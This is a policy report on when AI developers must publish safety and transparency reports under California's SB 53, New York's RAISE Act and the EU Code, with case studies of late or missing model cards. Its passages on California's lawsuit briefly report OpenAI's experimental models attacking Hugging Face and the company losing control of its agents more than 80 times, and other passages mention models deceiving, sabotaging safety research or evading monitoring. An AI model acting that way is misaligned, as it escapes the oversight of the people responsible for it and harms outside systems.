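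OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy both California's and the EU's rules. It treats the EU's Model Report and California's transparency report as the same document, although the Model Report goes to a regulator and the transparency report must be public. OpenAI also says it publishes details of its assessments in system cards or other reporting "when a model launches", but it doesn't define "launches".

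New York's RAISE Act requires a transparency report before or at deployment, as California does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York gives developers 72 hours to report accidents, compared with 15 days in California, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A new state office can write detailed rules, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The office might use them to settle some of the disputes about what counts as deployment.

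Illinois has also passed a law on transparency and safety frameworks, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes. No federal law sets a reporting date yet. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the state laws as an inspiration for a possible federal bill. SB 53 would not apply where federal law preempted it.

| Rule | Event that sets the deadline | What the developer must provide | Who receives it |
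|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 2025 policy | General availability | A technical report for the model family, at some later date | The public |
| OpenAI's framework | "Launch", without a definition | Details of its risk assessments | The public |
| SB 53, deployment | First access by a third party, unless mainly to develop or evaluate the model | A transparency report by that day | The public |
| SB 53, internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | The Office of Emergency Services |
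| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Deployment | A transparency report by that day | The public |
| EU Code | Placing the model on the EU market | A Model Report, or an interim one followed by the full report within 15 business days | The AI Office |

### Previews and selected customers

Google ties its full technical report to general availability, and it released one "experimental" model without a model card. Neither label would matter under SB 53. A developer could argue that the primary purpose of a preview is evaluation because it collects feedback from users. That argument is plausible if the preview is limited to 200 invited testers who fill in a questionnaire, but hard to believe if anyone can use it and the company promotes it to paying customers.

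If SB 53 had been in force in March 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was large enough to fall under it, Google's model card would probably have been about three weeks late. To be on time, a report on a public preview needs to come out on the first day of public access, the date British lawmakers later urged Google to use. It also needs to describe the version people get that day. When the finished product is released, the report needs an update that lists what changed.

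Releases to selected customers are harder to classify. OpenAI published its system card for the GPT-5.6 preview the day the first trusted partners got access, so it met the deadline even on the strictest reading. Whether the law required a card by then depends on whether the partners were evaluating the model, by looking for dangerous behaviour and reporting back, or using it as customers. A partner that uses the model to repair its own software is a customer, even if it also sends feedback.

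A bank that tries a model for a month before deciding whether to buy it is also evaluating the model, in the ordinary sense. Legislators probably meant the exception to cover people who help the developer test its product, but the text doesn't limit it to them. If every trial counted as evaluation, a developer could run long "trials" with large companies and publish nothing.

A better rule would make the report due when the first outside customer uses the model for its own work. One objection is that thieves would learn from such an early report that a powerful model exists and who might have it. The developer can mostly avoid this by omitting the customers' names and the details of the most dangerous results, which SB 53's redaction rules would probably allow. Anthropic published detailed results for Mythos before releasing it, so early publication is possible even for a model with unusual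 hacking skills.

### Internal use

A model that stays inside the company never triggers a launch deadline. The main reason to want an earlier deadline is METR's argument that such a model can already be dangerous. California's quarterly summaries partly meet this need, but if staff start using a model the day after the company sends a summary, the state may not learn of it for three months. The developer can also choose a slower schedule if it is "reasonable", a term SB 53 doesn't define.

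OpenAI's framework covers internal models only in some cases, related to the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and doesn't say when to report on them. An on-time report about internal use would reach the state before most company staff had access to the model, and a public version could follow on a regular schedule.

### Cheaper and updated models

Developers often sell a smaller, cheaper version of a leading model. They can make it by distillation, which trains the small model on the large model's answers. Suppose the large model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and the small one took 5 × 10²⁵, which is half of California's threshold. SB 53's definition doesn't mention the computing used to produce the large model's answers, so the developer could probably sell the small model without a transparency report, however capable it was.

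The result would be different if the developer had made the cheaper version by modifying the large model, since California's count would then include the original training. Developers of two equally capable models sold at the same low price could therefore have different legal duties, depending on how they made them. The result would also be different in Europe, where the AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure.

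A smaller, cheaper model should have its own report on the day it goes on sale, but the report can be short. If it does worse than the larger model on the same tests of dangerous skills, the developer can rely on much of its analysis of the larger model. The developer should still test the smaller model's safeguards separately, because they may be easier to get around.

SB 53 doesn't define how much an update must change a model for it to count as "substantially modified". It requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they decide, so each company largely sets its own threshold. OpenAI's framework lists reasons to update a report under the European rules, such as a material change in capabilities from further training, but doesn't give a numerical threshold for "material".

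Even a numerical threshold can fail if the company compares the wrong versions. Suppose a company counts a rise of 10 points on its hacking test as substantial, and releases four updates that each add 4 points. If it compares each update with the one before, it never has to report, although the score has risen by 16 points. It would have to report at the third update if it compared each one with the last version it reported on, because the score would then be 12 points higher. The second method is better, and a company could adopt it by adding one sentence to its framework.

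In Europe, a company that signs the Code must repeat the full process of assessing and managing risk before a significant update, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. OpenAI also checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. This exception made sense when new models were rare, but Google released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks, and a company working at that pace could use the exception almost every time. Each new model would still need its own report, so the missing updates would mainly affect customers who stayed with an older model.

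A report on an update is on time if it comes out before users get the new version. For a small change, a paragraph could be enough if it identifies the version, lists the tests the developer repeated and explains why the other results still hold.

### Published weights

Uploading a model's weights clearly counts as deployment under SB 53, because anyone can then copy and modify the model. A developer that publishes the weights of a new model must publish its report by the same day. It has a strong reason to publish the report earlier, because nobody can recall the copies.

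The law is less clear if the developer has already sold access to the same model. Suppose it puts a model on sale in March with a proper report, then publishes the unchanged weights in September. The duty to report applies to a new or substantially modified model, so on a literal reading the developer could publish the weights without another report. But the danger has changed a great deal, because users can now remove the safeguards that the March report relied on. The developer should publish a new assessment some weeks before the upload, including a test of how dangerous the model becomes after someone retrains it.

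People who modify the model afterwards usually have no duty to report. To be a frontier developer in California, a company must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations on a model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, New York also excludes companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them. If a small company removes the safeguards and offers the result to the public, there may be no report on that version. The original developer's report is then the only warning, which is another reason for it to cover modified versions.

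### The Midas Project's complaints

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 arose about a month after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that this was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. At that level, the company's Preparedness Framework required special safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. Midas found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place.

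OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests suggested GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the system card released with the model had clarified it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, didn't find the original wording ambiguous.

The timing weakens OpenAI's defence, because a company that can explain its framework in the same document that announces a model can choose the meaning after seeing the test results. Midas argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes. The decision to omit the safeguards therefore depended on an uncertain measurement, though this doesn't prove that OpenAI's reading was wrong.

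OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). It covers four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For most of them, it describes three risk tiers, with tier 3 the most dangerous.

In September, Midas alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three more times. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra didn't give a tier for any of the four dangers. If the Attorney General treated each release as one violation, the maximum fine would be $3 million.

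OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It described the new framework as an explanation of how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

This answers the complaint about cyberattacks fairly well. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for hacking under the old framework, and the new framework describes tier 3 in nearly the same terms, so a reader who compared the two could work out the tier. The new framework describes no tiers for manipulation, and OpenAI calls its approach exploratory, so it is hard to fault the company for leaving out a tier number.

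The complaint about loss of control is much stronger. According to Midas, the old framework has no category for loss of control, so a reader can't infer the missing result from it. The new framework has one and lists it among the risks whose severity and probability OpenAI currently estimates. If OpenAI made that estimate for GPT-6 Astra, SB 53 required a summary of the result by launch. Otherwise, OpenAI seems to have departed from its own framework.

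OpenAI could answer that its framework commits it to tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and to publishing details of the assessments but not specifically the tier numbers. It could also point to its system cards, which include findings on deception and sabotage that bear on loss of control. A court might accept those findings as a summary. But readers can't learn from them whether OpenAI thinks a model can reliably evade monitoring, which is the main difference between the lower tiers and the higher ones.

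Tyler Johnston, who founded Midas, stresses that SB 53 lets companies write their own rules but requires them to follow those rules. OpenAI exposed itself to the September complaint by publishing detailed tiers, and a vaguer framework would have given Midas less to work with. A developer can also revise its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If enforcement only holds companies to their own promises, lawyers will probably advise them to promise less.

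### What California has done since

In February, the Attorney General's office wouldn't confirm or deny that it was investigating the first complaint. It doesn't appear to have taken a public position on either complaint since then.

In August 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into a different matter, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. His office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

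California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announces a case about how OpenAI developed and tested its models, not about late or missing reports. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The suit may rely on these older laws partly because it also asks the court to order changes, while SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines.

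The attack came from experimental models that OpenAI was still testing, so no transparency report was due for them. The lawsuit therefore concerns a danger that a launch deadline can't address. It overlaps with the Midas complaints in one respect, because Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

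Two or three days after Bonta's office announced the suit, the governor's office announced further steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Mandatory standards could reduce the incentive to write a vague framework, because a company couldn't promise less than the standards required.

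### Checking that a report was on time

On November 10, 2026, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, its report on putting SB 53 into practice. Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and publish the evidence for them, and government bodies check the companies' claims. They think California still has to settle which companies the rules should cover and how detailed safety frameworks should be. It will also need more capacity to evaluate models and assess developers' claims.

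So far California has relied more on trusting companies than on checking their compliance. ARI objected in 2025 that SB 53 contains no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Both Midas complaints fit that pattern. An outside group compared OpenAI's promises with its published documents, and a magazine reported the findings.

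Outsiders can check whether a developer published its transparency report by launch. The report must give the model's release date, and anyone who saves a copy of the developer's website can show when the report appeared. But SB 53 doesn't require a developer to publish when it ran each test, so outsiders can't check whether the tests were also finished by launch. A company could finish its biology tests a week late and add the results to its system card without leaving any public sign of the delay.

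An employee could reveal this, and SB 53 protects staff who work on the most serious risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General. Otherwise the state would need the company's internal records. Bonta alleges in his complaint that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. California could avoid some of these disputes by requiring developers to include the test dates in the report and keep the supporting records.

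## What happened when reports came late or never came

When Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, no US law set a deadline for publishing the model's test results. Critics could only try to hold the company to its voluntary promises, which they did for the next five months. The case is unusually well documented because journalists started asking Google about the report while it was still missing.

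### Gemini 2.5 Pro from March to August 2025

Google launched the model on March 25 with an "experimental" label and advertised its lead on benchmarks, but didn't publish a model card. Outsiders could use the model and try to repeat some of the capability tests, but they couldn't find out whether Google had tested it for any severe danger.

On April 2, a Google DeepMind spokesperson said that pre-release testing had included "assurance evaluations" and that a report was coming. Google later said in its model card that people outside the development team run these evaluations, and that an internal safety council considers the results when it decides on a release. But in early April, the public had no list of tests, no results and no dates.

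Nolan and Kahn also asked whether the UK AI Security Institute or its American counterpart had tested the model. Google didn't answer, although it had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute. At the Seoul summit, Google had promised to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in its risk assessments. Its failure to answer is harder to excuse than the missing results, because a yes or no would hardly have helped a criminal or a competitor.

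Google published the card on April 16, 22 days after launch. Fortune counted six pages and TIME counted eight, and TIME found only a brief section on safety tests. Kahn and Nolan report that by then people could use the preview through two Google products, with some limits, and that Google was making it widely available to American college students.

Google called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate". It said it would later publish a more complete safety report, one for each model family. Kevin Bankston, the think-tank adviser who had criticised the thin card, also objected to having only one report per family. Developers often retrain a model for a special purpose such as coding or cybersecurity, and the new version can behave quite differently from the original, so the family's report might not cover it.

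A fuller version of the card came out on April 28, 34 days after launch, according to TIME. It mentioned "third-party external testers" but didn't name them. Google revised the card again on May 9 to cover the model version labelled May 6, so Google could evidently report within three days once it had a document to update.

Even the May card left out facts that readers needed. For harmful content, Google reported only changes from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. The March version broke the rules for text 7.0 percentage points less often than that model. This could mean a fall from 8% to 1% or from 40% to 33%, a difference that would matter to a parent or a school.

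Chemical weapons were another gap. Google's experts judged the model's answers to open-ended questions on biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, but Google ran no such assessment for chemical ones. It noted that its outside testers covered chemistry, but it didn't name them and published only its own results on weapons of mass destruction, so readers had to rely on findings they couldn't see.

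According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), the promised technical report appears to have come out in late June. By then, people had been using Gemini 2.5 Pro for about three months.

| Date in 2025 | What Google made public | What outsiders still couldn't check |
|---|---|---|
| March 25 | The model and its benchmark results | Whether Google had tested for severe dangers |
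| April 2 | A statement that it had tested before release | Which tests it ran, when, and with what results |
| April 16 | A short model card | Most of the detailed risk results, and who the outside testers were |
| April 28 | A fuller card that mentioned outside testers | Their names and findings |
| May 9 | Results for the May version | When Google ran each test |
| Late June | A longer report | Whether the UK institute had tested the model before launch |
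| August 29 | Confirmation that the institute had tested it | The exact dates of the outside tests |

### The lawmakers' letter

Sixty British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind on August 29 of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" in an open letter to its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, PauseAI UK's *Dear Sir Demis* (2025). The signatories came from several parties and included former defence secretary Lord Browne, Conservative MP Sir Desmond Swayne and Ben Lake of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) describes the campaign group's earlier protest outside the company's London office.

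The letter made three demands:

- Google should define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible.
- It should commit to publishing safety evaluation reports on a set timeline for all future releases.
- For each release, it should name the government agencies and independent third parties that tested the model, and give the exact dates of their tests.

The demand for names and dates would have helped most in this case, because with that information in April, nobody would have had to guess whether the British institute had taken part. A set timeline would help only together with the definition of deployment, because otherwise Google could move the starting date by calling a model experimental.

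Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. According to Nolan, a spokesperson said that its models go through rigorous safety checks, "including by U.K. AISI [the AI Security Institute] and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception".

That statement leaves out when the institute did its testing. Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after the March 25 release. It disclosed this five months after the release, following a letter from 60 lawmakers. Anything the institute found could have influenced later versions, including the finished one, but not the decision to open the model to the public.

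Whether Google broke a promise depends on which one the critics mean. The complaint that it published late rests mostly on the spirit of its promises, because neither the White House text nor the Seoul text set a deadline for publishing a model's results. Companies also agreed in Seoul to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so launching before the institute had seen the model wasn't a clear breach. The strongest complaint is that Google refused to explain the role of outside testers, because it had promised to do so and journalists had asked directly.

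Google's published reply didn't accept any of the three demands.

### Deep research, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

OpenAI had also published late that year, before Google did. Its deep research tool, which browses the web and writes long reports, became available to subscribers on the company's most expensive consumer plan on February 2, 2025. OpenAI published the system card on February 25, when it extended the tool to most of its other paying customers. The first users had waited 23 days, one day longer than Gemini's. Nolan and Kahn cite this as an earlier failure of the same kind. In both cases, the company seems to have waited until it widened access before publishing a report, although thousands of people were probably already using the product.

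OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, and decided not to publish a safety report for it. The company argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. The argument has some merit, because if o3 is more capable and OpenAI has judged it safe to release, a weaker model is unlikely to give an attacker skills that o3 lacks. The White House commitments also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so OpenAI may well not have been required to publish a report under them.

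But the argument depends on a comparison that OpenAI didn't publish. Kahn and Nolan point out that the company was promoting GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety evaluation had found some risks below the level that would block a release. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the newer model had crossed that level. OpenAI didn't publish its report on o3, the stronger model, until April 16, so customers had no report on either model for the first two days after GPT-4.1's release.

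General benchmarks also measure skill rather than safeguards. TechCrunch reported later in April that SplxAI, a startup that tests AI products for security problems, had run about 1,000 simulated cases and found that GPT-4.1 allowed deliberate misuse more often than GPT-4o. A business that had switched from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 would have wanted to know this. The problem could have existed no matter how far GPT-4.1 trailed o3 on mathematics or science. A page comparing the three models on the same tests of harmful requests would have been enough to reveal it or rule it out.

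xAI waited longer than Google or OpenAI had. It launched Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, and published a model card on August 20, 42 days later. Unlike GPT-4.1, Grok 4 was the company's new flagship, and xAI presented it as one of the most capable models in the world. It therefore couldn't use OpenAI's excuse.

It is harder to tell which reports were late in 2026. It isn't clear whether Google had published a full report when it launched Gemini 3.5, because its list of model cards mostly shows only when each was last updated. The main public complaint about OpenAI's 2026 reports came from the Midas Project and was about missing risk ratings, not lateness. The largest American developers may have been late less often since California's deadline took effect, but nobody appears to have published launch and report dates for enough models to show it.

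### A count of 857 Chinese releases

The widest available count covers only Chinese companies. SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and September 15, 2026 by nine leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. Reuters reported the results on October 9, and China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises them.

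For each release, the researchers looked for a published safety result they could match to that specific model and checked whether it was available by launch. The summary gives three of the figures below, and the other two follow by subtraction.

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All releases reviewed | 857 | 100% |
| A safety result for the model, available by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
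| A safety result for the model, but not by launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no result matched to the model | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

Reports were missing far more often than they were late. Only 22 releases had a result that came out after launch, while 826 had no matching result. The arguments over Google's 22-day delay and OpenAI's 23-day delay are about companies that did eventually publish.

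The count can't show how many of the models went untested because, as China Economic Review notes, the companies could have run tests privately. There is good reason to think that some did. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, has run a safety benchmark since April 2024. CAICT works with an industry alliance to get companies to take part, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI. A developer could have submitted its model to these tests without publishing any results itself.

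Chinese developers may also see little reason to publish. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of a major AI conference in Shanghai, found that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as complying with rules. The authorities focus mainly on information security and the content AI systems produce, and a company can satisfy these regulators without publishing its results. Several people at the conference also argued that American limits on chip sales leave Chinese companies with fewer resources for testing, which would mean that some results are missing because the tests were never run.

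The 3.6% figure also gives every release equal weight. The nine companies averaged about 95 releases each, 857 in total, which must include many minor versions. If a company released a flagship with a thorough report on launch day and 19 smaller versions with none, it would score 5%, even if most of its customers used the flagship. A count limited to flagships would be more useful to someone worried about severe dangers. It could give a much higher figure or a similar one.

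The requirement to match each result to a specific model is also strict. A developer that reports once per model family, as Google said it would in 2025, could score badly even with a good report. GPT-4.1 would count as a zero. The period begins in 2021, two years before the White House commitments made such reports a common expectation for large American developers.

The figures don't show that Chinese developers are worse without the same count for American and European companies. Chinese developers may well be worse, since Alibaba and DeepSeek earned no points for risk results in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, but most of the other companies earned none either. Future of Life Institute's latest index, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), gave failing grades to one company each from China, the United States and Europe, and ranked the French developer Mistral last.

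But accounting for these limits does little to improve the launch-day record. Even if two-thirds of the 857 releases were too minor or too old to need a report, and all nine safety results published by launch were for the other third, only about 3% of that third would have had one.

### Findings that would have mattered at launch

The best way to tell whether a delay did harm is to look in the late reports for something people needed to know at launch. The clearest example is in the card for deep research, where OpenAI disclosed that several of its biology tests suggested its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, a capability that would have raised the risk rating to "high".

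Governments and biosecurity specialists would have wanted that warning on February 2. It covered a tool already on sale and the company's models in general, so it was also a forecast of what OpenAI might release next. But nobody has shown that anyone would have acted differently with three more weeks' notice. OpenAI judged that deep research itself was still below the "high" level, and it expanded access on the day it published the warning.

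Gemini 2.5 Pro is a milder example. By May 9 at the latest, Google had disclosed that the model had set off Google's early warning for help with cyberattacks. The warning was mainly about future models, and it led Google to speed up its work on safeguards. In separate tests that required the model to attack systems on its own, the March version solved 75 of 76 easy challenges, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones.

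A company deciding whether to defend itself against AI-assisted hackers could have used that information in March. The company probably would not have avoided Gemini as a result, since the danger came from what other people might do with the model. The biology finding seems considerably more important than the other one, mostly because the potential harm is greater.

Neither example involves a danger so severe that the developer should obviously have cancelled the launch, and no known injury or attack has been traced to either delay. But this is limited reassurance, because a late report may leave out the most embarrassing results. And when a model has no report, as with GPT-4.1, there is nothing to draw an example from, however bad its results were.

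For those models, any bad news has to come from outsiders, as it did when SplxAI tested GPT-4.1. Another case followed the launch of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai said rivalled Anthropic's Mythos 5 in defending against cyberattacks. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.ai said it had added several layers of protection by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai also held back the model's weights for a time on safety grounds.

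About six weeks later, Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the safeguards weak and that people could easily use the model to produce harmful content. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so an independent test would be better evidence. Still, the finding is plausible for a model with published weights, since users who download them can remove all three layers.

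If Anthropic is right, customers learned in late September what they needed to know in August. They needed figures showing how often the safeguards failed, both on Z.ai's servers and on a downloaded copy, but at launch they had only a description of the safeguards.

### What the delays prevented

Some of the losses are certain because they follow from the dates. For 22 days, nobody outside Google and its testers could compare Gemini 2.5 Pro's risk results with another model's, because Google hadn't published them. For two weeks after Google said it had tested the model before release, the public had no document to check that claim against. The UK institute couldn't advise Google on the launch if it had no access until afterwards. GPT-4.1 customers never received the comparison that OpenAI used to justify the missing report.

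Without test dates, Bankston and other critics also couldn't tell whether to demand that a company postpone its launch to finish testing or just publish results it was withholding.

It is much less certain that reports published on time would have changed a launch. Perhaps specialists would have read the warning about biology on February 2 and persuaded OpenAI to limit deep research. But developers have released models even when worse results were publicly known. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in 2026 with a "critical" rating for hacking, its highest level. A warning that an earlier tool was approaching "high" would probably not have stopped its launch, though it might have led some customers to add their own safeguards.

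The British institute's late access raises a different concern, because an outside test before launch can find a problem the developer missed, which the developer can then fix quietly, without public pressure. Nobody knows whether the institute would have found such a problem in Gemini 2.5 Pro. A missed chance to find one leaves no evidence, so the lack of a known example is a poor guide to the size of the loss.

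### Whether late reports still led to change

Some pressure after launch did work. Google published a fuller card 12 days after Bankston and others had criticised the short one, though it may have planned to do so anyway. It covered the next version of the model within three days. In August, in direct response to the letter, it confirmed the role of the UK institute, which it had declined to discuss in April.

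Nolan reported it 157 days after launch, when it had little practical value for customers because they had long since chosen a model. It was more useful to lawmakers, who could use the case to argue for firm dates and named testers. Bankston had argued in April that if companies kept failing to meet their commitments, lawmakers would have to impose requirements that the companies couldn't avoid. California adopted a launch-day deadline later in 2025, although there is no direct evidence that the Gemini case caused it.

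Companies also responded to criticism in opposite ways. In April 2025, Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's first card for Gemini, and safety researchers complained about both. In December, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) still found major gaps in what Meta, xAI and several Chinese developers disclosed about their risk assessments. By the following summer, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth in the institute's ranking, while xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. OpenAI had the best grade for risk assessment, partly because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with various outside testers.

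These grades come from reviewers chosen by an advocacy group and cover much more than reports, so they can't isolate the effect of one late report. But they are consistent with the view that public criticism helps when a company already wants to look responsible and does little when the company doesn't mind a failing grade.

Criticism also requires someone to notice that a report is missing. Journalists asked about Gemini 2.5 Pro within eight days because Google had promised reports on its major models and had published them before. Few of the 813 Chinese releases without any safety disclosure drew such questions. SemiAnalysis found the missing disclosures by reviewing nearly six years of launches, by which time many of the models had presumably gone out of use.
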